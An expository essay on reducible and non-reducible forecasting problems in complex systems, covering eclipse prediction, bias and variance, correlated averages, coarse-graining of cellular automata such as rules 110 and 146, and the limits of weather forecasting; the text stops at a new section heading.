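# Reducible and non-reducible problems: when a confident forecast is possible in complex adaptive systems

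## What makes a forecasting problem reducible

Forecasting means stating in advance what a system will do and how sure one is of it. Complex adaptive systems are among the hardest things to forecast. They consist of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to results, such as the drivers in a city, the firms in an economy or the speakers of a language. Nobody can list in advance everything that will happen in one of these systems next Tuesday. But a supermarket manager can usually order about the right amount of bread for that day without knowing who any of the customers will be.

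A forecasting problem is reducible if a forecaster can predict its target reliably from a description much simpler than the full system. The manager's problem is reducible because that description needs little more than recent bread sales and the day of the week. A problem is non-reducible if nobody knows such a description, or if none can exist.

Forecasters never have full detail about a system, so they need to know which problems they can solve without it. An older view of prediction did not make this distinction. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. In this view, forecasts fail because of ignorance, and the remedy is always more detail. *Facing Complexity* (Gershenson, 2011) traces doubts about this view to Henri Poincaré's late nineteenth-century work on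 three bodies under mutual gravity, and then to the study of chaos, which showed that a system can follow exact laws and still be unpredictable over the long term.

### The five parts of a forecasting problem

Reducibility is a property of a forecasting problem, not of a system alone. A forecasting problem consists of a system, a target quantity, a time horizon, a tolerated error and the information available to the forecaster. Changing any of these can make a reducible problem non-reducible.

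In 1887, Theodor von Oppolzer published the elements of every solar eclipse up to the year 2161, including the total eclipse that crossed northern Spain 139 years later, on the evening of 12 August 2026 (Espenak and Meeus, 2006, *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses*). Espenak and Meeus computed 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. To calculate an eclipse, astronomers need to know how the Sun, Moon and Earth move and almost nothing else about them.

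Whether a person in Teruel will see the eclipse is a different forecasting problem, because it depends on local cloud. According to OKDIARIO's *Eclipse total del 12 de agosto* (2026), the Spanish weather agency AEMET could offer only base rates in late May, meaning how often the sky had been clear or nearly clear at that time of day on 11–13 August over the previous sixteen years. Less than two weeks before the eclipse, the local weather still could not be predicted. AEMET began its daily cloud bulletins on 7 August, according to Telecinco's *La Aemet advierte de que las nubes podrían dificultar la visibilidad* (2026). Telecinco's *La Aemet publica la predicción para el día del eclipse* (2026) reports that on the eve of the eclipse the agency was still unsure what effect clouds growing over the eastern mountains would have.

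The tolerated error matters just as much. Astronomers can forecast the date of a solar eclipse in the year 3000, but not which towns its shadow will cross. They compute the Moon's position on a uniform atomic time scale, but where the shadow falls also depends on how far the Earth has turned by then, and the Earth's rotation is irregular. Tides slow it, and fluid motions in the core probably disturb it further. For the year 3000, Espenak and Meeus put the standard error of time measured by the Earth's rotation at 1,885 seconds. Since the Earth turns one degree in 240 seconds, an error of that size would shift the shadow's path 7.9 degrees of longitude east or west, which is nearly 900 km at the equator.

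More information would help forecast the town. The formula for that standard error depends on how long before the eclipse the measurements of the Earth's rotation stop. With measurements up to 2900, it would give an error of under a minute for the same eclipse, or about a fifth of a degree.

Finally, whether a problem is reducible depends on the forecast horizon. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, reports that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) gives a shorter limit of about 50 million years for a fully calibrated astronomical time scale. Beyond such horizons, forecasters can still estimate probabilities. Laskar simulated 1,000 slightly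 different versions of the solar system over five billion years, and Mercury's orbit became very elongated in about 1% of them. That 1% is a usable forecast about Mercury's orbit, even though nobody can predict the planet's position that far ahead.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People call a forecast "irreducibly" uncertain for at least three different reasons, and often slide from one to another.

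Statisticians use "irreducible error" to mean the error that remains even with the best possible model. Someone who knows only that a die is fair will guess the next roll correctly one time in six on average, and refining the model will not improve those odds.

In computer science, a process is computationally irreducible if its result cannot be found with much less computation than running the process. Such a process may involve no chance. A forecaster can know the rule and the starting state exactly and still have no way to get the answer early.

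A forecast can also require facts that nobody can gather. The equations for planetary motion are well understood and computers solve them quickly, but errors in the forecast grow tenfold every 10 million years. To extend the horizon by 10 million years, an astronomer must know the starting positions ten times more exactly, and to extend it by 20 million, a hundred times more exactly. Eventually the required precision exceeds what any instrument can provide.

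Each case needs a different remedy. Adding a variable may reduce a statistical model's error without making a computationally irreducible process any faster to simulate. A faster computer does not provide a measurement of the Earth's position. A statistical model's poor score is not evidence that the process lacks a computational shortcut.

### Bias, variance and noise

The statistical meaning has an exact form. Suppose an outcome y equals f(x) + ε, where x stands for the inputs the forecaster has, f is the true average outcome for those inputs, and ε is scatter around it with mean zero. The forecaster does not know f and fits an approximation f̂ to a sample of past cases. Averaged over the samples that might have turned up, and over new outcomes, the expected squared error at x is:

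E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)) + Var(ε)

The cross terms vanish because the scatter in a new case is independent of the sample used to fit the model. The first term on the right is the square of the bias, which is how far off the model is on average, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The second is the variance, which is how much the fitted model would differ from sample to sample. The last term is the noise.

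In a hypothetical example, a commuter who leaves at eight takes 30 minutes on average, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 6 minutes. Her phone predicts the journey time from her departure time alone. Its predictions vary with the months of data used to train it, and they average 33 minutes with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 3² + 2² + 6² = 49, so the typical error is 7 minutes. Even the best possible prediction from departure time alone would have a typical error of 6 minutes.

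But suppose that it rains on half of all mornings, and that the trip takes 35 minutes on average in the rain and 25 in the dry. Rain then accounts for 25 of the 36 units of noise variance that seemed irreducible. If the phone's forecast takes rain into account, the remaining variance is 11, which is a standard deviation of about 3.3 minutes.

Yan and Rahal (2025) raise this objection to the usual terminology in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They write that statements about irreducibility "are entirely conditional on information sets". They divide the gap between prediction and outcome into four parts. Three are epistemic, meaning that they come from a lack of knowledge: the model has the wrong form, the outcome is badly measured, or the inputs are missing or badly measured. The fourth is aleatoric, the real randomness that remains. When analysts estimate the noise term from the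 data they have, the estimate combines the effect of missing inputs with randomness, and nothing in the data separates the two. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how close a field has come to its limit. They point to research on people's lives, where conventional surveys predicted poorly but newer work with administrative records and even childhood essays is, in their judgement, beginning to reach high accuracy.

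They also observe that the remainder depends on the question. A person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now, and predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

The objection is sound. An outcome is not unpredictable just because today's models fail to predict it. But the objection is less useful to a forecaster with a deadline, who has to work with the information she can get by then. The idea of a perfect set of inputs is also somewhat imprecise. If the world is deterministic and the inputs may include all of it, aleatoric error is zero by definition. It is therefore better to define irreducible error as the error that remains for the best possible model given a stated set of information. Other people can then test whether a new input lowers it.

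### A thousand coin tosses

Many successful forecasts rely on averaging. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, almost nothing about the sequence is predictable, but the share of heads will very probably be between 45% and 55%.

To see why, score each toss 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A single toss has mean 0.5 and variance σ² = 0.25. The share of heads is the sum of n scores divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n separate variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If every pair has correlation ρ, each covariance is ρσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

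Var(share) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent tosses, ρ is zero and the variance is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.6 percentage points. The limits of 45% and 55% are more than three standard deviations from 50%, so the forecast holds about 99.8% of the time.

Now suppose each pair of tosses has a correlation of 0.1. Two such tosses agree 55% of the time, compared with 50% for independent ones, a difference that someone watching a few dozen pairs would hardly notice. But the bracket in the formula is now 1 + 99.9 = 100.9, so the variance rises to about 0.025 and the standard deviation to about 16 percentage points. Averaging a thousand of these tosses reduces the variance only about as much as averaging ten independent ones. Even with a million tosses, the standard deviation is still about 16 points.

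The reason is the number of terms. The tosses' own variances supply only n terms, one for each toss, so after division by n² their contribution shrinks as n grows. There are n(n − 1) pair terms, a number that grows as fast as n², so their contribution does not shrink. For the same reason, averaging still works when each toss is correlated with only a few others. If each toss has a correlation of 0.1 with ten others and none with the rest, the bracket is only 2 and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. Averaging fails when interaction connects most parts with most others, directly or through a shared cause.

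The correlation alone does not settle how badly the old forecast does. Here are three arrangements that all give a correlation of 0.1, to one decimal place, between any two tosses:

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the share | Chance of 45–55% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fair tosses, for comparison | 1.6 points | 99.8% |
| Nine runs in ten are independent; in the tenth, all tosses come up the same | 16 points | about 90% |
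| Draws from an urn that starts with nine red and nine blue balls; each ball drawn goes back with two more of its colour (red counts as heads) | 16 points | about 23% |
| Someone secretly picks one of two bent coins, with 34% or 66% heads, and uses it for every toss | 16 points | practically none |

Any single toss is fair in every row, so a forecaster could understand single tosses completely and still have no idea which row she was in. She needs to know how the tosses depend on one another. With the bent coins this is easy to learn, because she can nearly always tell from the first hundred tosses which coin is in use. From then on she can forecast the final share to within a few points.

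### Feedback, emergence and adaptation

The urn is a small feedback loop, a chain of causes through which a system's output changes its later input. The feedback is amplifying because an early run of red makes later red more likely. The same kind of feedback makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker, and makes a busy restaurant busier when passers-by take the crowd as a recommendation.

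Damping feedback works in the opposite direction. A thermostat turns the heating off as the room warms. Shoppers who join the shortest checkout queue keep the queues about equal without being told to. In the formula, damping appears as a negative correlation, which pushes the bracket below 1 and makes the average more predictable than that of independent parts. So having many interacting parts is not alone a reason to give up on forecasting a system.

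Real complex adaptive systems contain both reducible and non-reducible problems, and their parts change their behaviour when something disturbs them. In city traffic, for example, a driver who hears of a jam takes another road and moves the jam. Gershenson estimates that one can predict a vehicle's position for not much more than two minutes, because it depends on other drivers, pedestrians and traffic lights, and a slight change in one car's path can spread through the city. He concludes from cases like this that one cannot reduce the future of a complex system to the separate behaviour of its components.

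That is true of the coins as well, but another kind of reduction is still possible. Emergence occurs when a whole has a pattern that none of its parts has. In a motorway jam, every car moves forwards while the jam creeps backwards, and a traffic engineer can follow the jam without knowing anything about the individual drivers. Some emergent patterns last. For example, walkers who each take the shortest way across a lawn wear a path into it, and later walkers follow that path. An emergent institution, such as a language or a system of prices, is a lasting social order that results from many people's actions but that none of them designed.

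Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, uses emergence to defend forecasting in general. In his view, nearly every science aims at coarse-grained properties, where coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only selected large-scale features. Researchers found the laws of heat and of fluids by ignoring most of what molecules do, and he believes the same holds for all natural and social sciences with empirical foundations. The record in physics supports him, but it is weaker evidence for the social sciences than he allows because people, unlike molecules, adapt. A large-scale regularity in a city can last for decades and then end because people have changed their habits.

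### Confidence in a forecast, and confidence that there is none

The usual test of stated confidence is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ninety of them. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who repeats the sixteen-year frequency of clear skies over Teruel every August may be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in choosing this year's viewing spot.

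The claim that nobody can forecast something needs its own evidence, because someone can lack a good forecast without having reason to think that none exists. The strongest support for the claim is a proof. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical systems whose future would be unknowable even to Laplace's all-knowing intellect. Such proofs concern idealised systems, so applying one to an economy requires first showing that the economy is of that kind. There may also be no general method for finding one's own limits. The preprint *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that an algorithmic agent cannot verify its own maximal prediction horizon in all cases. That would still allow success in particular cases, such as the planets.

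A record of failed forecasts is weaker evidence that a problem is non-reducible. Sornette concedes that earthquake prediction has failed persistently, and there is a theory that explains why. It holds that a large earthquake is only a small one that did not stop, so nothing distinguishes it at the start. He still objects to treating the question as closed, and points to programmes that collect forecasts in advance and score them against the earthquake catalogue. Such testing seems the right response, though it may not show that earthquakes can be predicted.

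Two limits on eclipse prediction differ in how firm they are. Espenak writes in *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* that fluctuations in the Earth's rotation "cannot be predicted with the current state of knowledge", but a better theory of the Earth's core might change that. Laskar's limit on predicting the planets' motion comes from a measured rate of error growth in equations that astronomers already trust, so a better theory of gravity would be unlikely to change it much.

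## Cellular automata and processes without shortcuts

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. The rule is short and exact, and anyone can copy the starting colours without error, so noise and missing information cannot make an automaton hard to forecast. Researchers therefore use cellular automata to study the limits of prediction.

### Eight cases and a rule number

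In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row and each is black or white. All cells update at once, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three neighbouring cells can form eight patterns, from 111 to 000, where 1 is black and 0 is white. A rule gives the middle cell's new colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

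Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, numbered the rules by reading the eight answers as a binary number. This is rule 110:

| Left cell, cell, right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of a 1 in this place | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The patterns that give black are worth 64, 32, 8, 4 and 2, which add up to 110. Under the same numbering, rule 128 makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbours are already black.

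Wolfram recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?* that he ran all the elementary rules on a computer in 1981, expecting simple rules to behave simply. Some did not, and he later sorted the rules into four classes. Under class 1 rules, the row reaches a steady state whatever its starting colours. Under class 2 rules, it ends in repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as rule 110, produce small structures that move across a regular background and interact when they meet. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call this sorting somewhat subjective and know of no classification that everyone accepts.

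### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram hypothesizes that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding the row after a million steps takes about as much work as running the rule that far. He formulated the idea by 1984, according to Wolfram Science's *History [of computational irreducibility]*. He distinguishes irreducibility from chaos, because a system can be very sensitive to small errors and still have a formula for its future.

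Some rules that look random have shortcuts, so a random appearance is weak evidence that a rule is irreducible. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives rule 90 as its example of class 3. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After two steps, the same relation holds with the cells two places away on either side, because the cell's own earlier colour reaches it from both neighbours and cancels out. The same is true for every power of two, so after four steps the relation holds with the cells four places away. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so a forecaster can replace a million steps with seven jumps. For rule 60, Wolfram Science's *[Examples of] reducible systems* gives a method for finding a cell's colour from the binary digits of its position and of the step number.

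Universality is stronger evidence. A system is universal if, given the right starting state, it can carry out any computation a computer can. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that rule 110 is universal. Some questions about rule 110 are therefore undecidable, meaning that no single method can answer them for every starting row. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Because rule 110 can run any program, an algorithm that could always tell whether a starting row will ever produce a given pattern could also solve Turing's problem.

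Undecidability concerns the indefinite future. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 for a fixed number of steps is "P-complete". This means that if many processors working together could jump far ahead in rule 110 from any starting row, they could similarly speed up every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

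These proofs do not extend to the rest of classes 3 and 4. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no elementary rule besides 110 that had been proved irreducible. For the others, Wolfram relies on experiments and on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly every process that does not settle into something simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. He applies this principle to nature as well as to automata. Tabatabaei Ghomi grants both claims for the sake of argument but considers both open to objection.

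A forecaster also cannot tell from a system's parts whether it has a shortcut. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigned rules 36, 37 and 5 to the cells in turn along the row. When all cells follow any one of these rules, the row soon shows only frozen or oscillating patterns. On suitably coded starting rows, however, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of rule 110 exactly, so the mixture is universal, like rule 110. On longer rows with random starting colours, between 91% and 100% of runs settled into imitating rule 110. Riedel and Zenil (2018) had already obtained rule 110 by combining two or three simpler rules.

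### Simplify first, or evolve first

Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that rule 110 is irreducible, but they argue that physicists seldom want to know the colour of every cell, and that a coarse-grained version of an irreducible system may be easy to predict.

To look for such versions, they divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with one cell of a new, shorter row. A fixed table, P, gives the new cell's colour for every possible block. Different blocks can receive the same colour, so this step discards information. Israeli and Goldenfeld then look for a second automaton, B, that can evolve the short row in place of the original automaton, A. For every starting row a, they require that

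P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a))

where Aᴺ means N steps of A. Running A for N steps and then simplifying must give the same row as simplifying first and then running B for one step. If this holds once for every row, it holds for any number of repetitions. The forecaster can then simplify at the start and never go back to the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld allow no approximation.

Their best example is rule 146, which belongs to class 3. It gives black for the patterns 111, 100 and 001 (128 + 16 + 2) and white for all others. They group the cells in threes and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. The short row then follows rule 128, which belongs to class 1. Here is a row of fifteen cells, with only white cells beyond it at the start:

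| Step of rule 146 | Cells, in blocks of three | Simplified row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

One step of rule 128 also turns 0 1 1 1 0 into 0 0 1 0 0, since only the middle cell has black cells on both sides. If the last block starts as 100 instead of 001, the row after three steps is 000 000 111 101 010, which differs in its details but still gives the same simplified row.

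This always works because rule 146 can produce three adjacent black cells in only one way, from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. (The pattern 1001 produces two adjacent black cells, but never a third beside them.) Those five can only come from seven adjacent black cells the step before, and those seven from nine. Nine adjacent black cells, in turn, always leave three black cells in the middle after three steps. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were entirely black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

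The short row has a third of the cells and needs a third of the steps. Even that shorter run is unnecessary, because under rule 128 every stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end per step until it is gone.

### How much a reduction is worth

A reduction can be exact and still be of little use to a forecaster. Suppose coin tosses decide whether each of a million cells starts black or white, and the cells then follow rule 146. Three adjacent black cells can exist after fifteen steps only if the starting row had an unbroken run of 33 black cells, and the chance of that is less than one in ten thousand. From then on, the simplified row is almost certainly blank, while the original cells keep producing patterns that look random. The reduction helps forecast how long large black areas last, but little else.

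The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 gives a forecaster even less information. Israeli and Goldenfeld noticed that under rule 110 the pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row. They group the cells in fives and count a block as 1 if it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise. Once rule 110 has run, every block is 0, so the short row follows rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. The condition holds exactly, so a universal automaton has a predictable coarse-grained version. However, a forecaster learns from it only that one pattern will never come back, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this version trivial.

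Other reductions of rule 110 discard only details that do not affect later cells. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 possible blocks always lead to the same later cells, so 63 symbols are enough. With blocks of twelve, 1,131 of the 4,096 symbols are unnecessary. The automaton that remains is as complex as rule 110. These reductions may save a fixed share of the work, but the work still grows with the number of steps. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility".

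To reduce a complex rule to a simple one, a forecaster has to discard details that affect later states and find a quantity that those details don't affect. In rule 146, if a mixed block changes from 001 to 100, the change can spread along the row without limit. The reduction still works because such changes never affect which blocks are entirely black.

For some systems, people also care about that quantity. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld count the cars in blocks of two cells and get an automaton with three colours, which shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. It omits only which half of a half-full block the car is in. But rule 184 is much simpler than rule 110, so this success does not show that irreducible systems have useful reductions.

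Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried other universal automata, including one by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that has fourteen colours and a rule that leaves some cases undefined. In those cases, they let the cell keep its colour. They could then reduce the automaton to a four-colour one that never changes and shows three kinds of lasting structure. This is a better result than rule 0 because a forecaster can use it to work out where those structures will be at any later time. But it depends on how they chose to complete the rule.

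They also describe an automaton in which each cell has two parts, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. The second part is easy to forecast if you ignore the first. This proves that an irreducible system can have a predictable aspect that is not trivial. The case is contrived, though, because the two parts never influence each other, whereas the parts of a city or an economy would.

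### The sixteen rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some kind of reduction for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four classes. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Rule 154 and its versions belong to class 2, so whether they found a reduction did not depend only on how complex a rule's behavior looks.

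In 2004 they did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. By 2006 they suspected computing power. They argued that the enormous table for large blocks follows entirely from the eight cases of the original rule, so it contains no more information than those cases and must be full of regularities. In their experiments, random automata with more regular tables were easier to reduce. They did not prove that every rule has a reduction at some block size.

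Part of their evidence does not apply to the sixteen rules. They found that as blocks grow, almost all automata have some missing pattern, like 01010 in rule 110, and therefore reduce to rule 0. Under rule 30, however, changing the colour of a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's new colour, and each of the other fifteen rules has the same property for the left or right neighbour. Every row therefore has a possible previous row, which can be constructed one cell at a time. Since no pattern is ever missing, none of the sixteen rules can reduce to rule 0 in this way, whatever the block size. Any reductions they have must be of another kind.

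Later searches have gone further but have not settled the matter, because there are so many tables to check. Each table colours every one of the 2ᴺ possible blocks of N cells black or white, so there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ tables. That is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, built up each table one block at a time and abandoned it as soon as it broke the condition. On a laptop, they covered every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven. They estimated that the older method would have needed about 10²⁷ years, even at a millisecond per table.

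Song and Grochow found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the sixteen rules. They searched only for reductions from one elementary rule to another. An earlier algorithm by Krzysztof Magiera and Witold Dzwinel reached blocks of seven and could find reductions to automata with more colours. Song and Grochow leave open whether the sixteen rules can be reduced, because nobody has a general way to prove that a rule has no reduction at any block size.

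### Whether irreducible means unpredictable

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, argues that computational irreducibility does not make a system unpredictable. He considers several precise meanings that Wolfram's claim could have and argues that each rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise.

If irreducibility means undecidability, no single algorithm can predict every case, but many algorithms could still each work for a broad range of cases.

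It could also mean that no other algorithm has a lower time complexity, which is how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm with lower time complexity is guaranteed to be faster only when the problem is large enough. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. Another doubles the total n times. The second has a far lower time complexity, but an inefficient version of it can be slower than the first for up to about ten generations.

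Some problems take too long to solve exactly but have quick approximate solutions. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. No known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time when there are many towns, but fast methods find routes that are short enough for most purposes. Tabatabaei Ghomi regards coarse-graining as another example.

He argues more broadly that predictions come in degrees. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. He imagines two forecasters who are both right on six days out of ten. The one who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66. No scientific forecast, including one of an eclipse, is perfectly precise and certain over unlimited time. If "unpredictable" meant falling short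 of that standard, the word would be useless because it would apply to every natural system.

This argument shows that irreducibility alone does not rule out a useful forecast, but it does not provide one. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of coarse-graining reduces rule 110 to rule 0, which is about the least informative reduction available. He also overstates his case when he writes that irreducibility disappears in any coarse-grained view. The 63-symbol version of rule 110 is as complex as the original, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain rule 30 at all.

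Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems are partly predictable. He writes that each has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can work out with limited effort, and that science typically concentrates on these. To test whether machine learning could find these pockets, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million samples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide, and had it continue new ones. The network was usually right where the behaviour was simple, but where the behaviour was complicated it was often roughly right and wrong in the details, and its errors grew from step to step. The network was fairly small, and Wolfram does not rule out that more training would improve it further.

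There are infinitely many pockets of reducibility, but a forecaster needs one that contains her own target. In rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found new missing patterns at every block size they examined, none of which contained a shorter missing pattern. Each gives a permanent and entirely reliable forecast, but hardly anyone would want it. Wolfram observes that people often cannot choose their questions to suit what is predictable.

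For example, someone could set up rule 110 to search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists. The forecaster can be certain that 01010 will not reappear in the row, but that does not help her predict whether the search will ever stop.

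## Weather and the growth of small errors

A forecaster can copy the starting row of a cellular automaton exactly but can only estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Weather stations, balloons and satellites sample the atmosphere at scattered points, and every instrument has some error. A weather forecast therefore starts from a slightly wrong state, and how far ahead it stays useful depends on how fast that error grows.

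The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied this growth in a system of three equations that he solved on an early computer:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(r − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − bz

The equations describe a layer of fluid heated from below. Here x is the speed and direction in which the fluid turns over, y and z describe how temperature varies within it, and σ, r and b are constants. The equations contain no randomness, yet Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found that slightly different starting states can develop into considerably different ones. This property, called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, is the core of chaos. Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in the paper, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

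The equations are a crude approximation even for heated fluids, according to lecture notes from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. But Lorenz also had a more general argument. A system that stays within fixed bounds must eventually return close to an earlier state. If nearby states always stayed close, the system would then keep repeating its earlier course almost exactly. So if it never settles into repetition, nearby states must usually move apart. Weather stays within bounds and, apart from its daily and yearly cycles, does not repeat. Since observations always contain error, Lorenz concluded that "precise very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent."

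### Ten doublings

Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast is useful until its error is 1,000 times the initial one. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. In general:

horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

If better instruments make the initial error 1,000 times smaller, the error can double ten more times before the forecast fails, which adds only 20 days. Laskar's limit for the planets has the same form, but is measured in millions of years instead of days.

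Selz and Craig (2026) say in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that errors as large as those in today's forecasts double in about a day. Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by about a day. Forecasts have improved in such steps, and Selz and Craig credit fifty years of better starting estimates and better models with making them both longer and more accurate.

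Meteorologists often measure a forecast's skill by the correlation between the predicted and observed departures from normal across a map. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation is above 0.6. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Pangu-Weather, a leading machine-learned model, on the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface. This surface is about 5.5 km up, and its height shows where the large highs and lows are. The model's forecasts of this height stayed useful for 9.3 days.

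### Why better measurement may stop helping

The doubling rule sets no final limit on how far ahead we can forecast, because a smaller initial error always extends the forecast. Six years after his first paper, Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have such a limit. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids follow exact laws but that no observer can distinguish them from systems with real randomness.

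His reason was that errors in small features grow faster. A depression a thousand kilometres wide changes over days, while a shower cloud can form and vanish within an hour. An error about the cloud soon becomes an error about the cluster of storms around it, and later about the depression. When forecasters observe smaller features, they remove the slow-growing errors and are left with faster-growing ones.

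A geometric series shows how this can produce a limit. Suppose an error needs five days to spread from features 4,000 km wide to features 8,000 km wide. In the classical theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the time for such a step is proportional to size to the power 2/3, so each halving of size multiplies it by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. An error that starts in infinitely small features then reaches the largest ones after

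5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

| Width of the largest features with errors at the start | Time until the error reaches features 8,000 km wide |
|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 2,000 km | 8.1 days |
| 1,000 km | 10.1 days |
| 500 km | 11.4 days |
| 8 km | 13.4 days |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 days |

In this example, extending perfect observations from scales of 4,000 km down to 2,000 km lengthens the forecast by three days, while extending them from 8 km down to zero lengthens it by about three hours.

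The limit exists only because the terms shrink. If every step took five days, the sum would grow forever and the simple doubling rule would hold. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reports that turbulence theory suggests a built-in limit for three-dimensional flow but none for two-dimensional flow. The atmosphere has features of both. Because it is a thin layer, its largest systems move almost as if in two dimensions, and the distribution of energy among sizes changes at around 400 km. A realistic series would therefore start with several terms of similar length and shrink only in the later ones, but its sum would still be finite.

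According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while stressing results for the energy distribution of three-dimensional turbulence. A stronger objection comes from *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), which reports calculations for two-dimensional flow in which interactions among many motions made the large ones more predictable.

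Even if Lorenz was right, the limit he proposed is probably not why most forecasts fail today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest features held most of the initial error in their ensembles, and suggested that regional forecasts may often fail for that reason. Selz and Craig (2023) estimate in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that fast error growth from small scales would dominate only once initial errors fell to 10–20% of their current size.

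Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who extrapolated it from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days.

### Fifty forecasts instead of one

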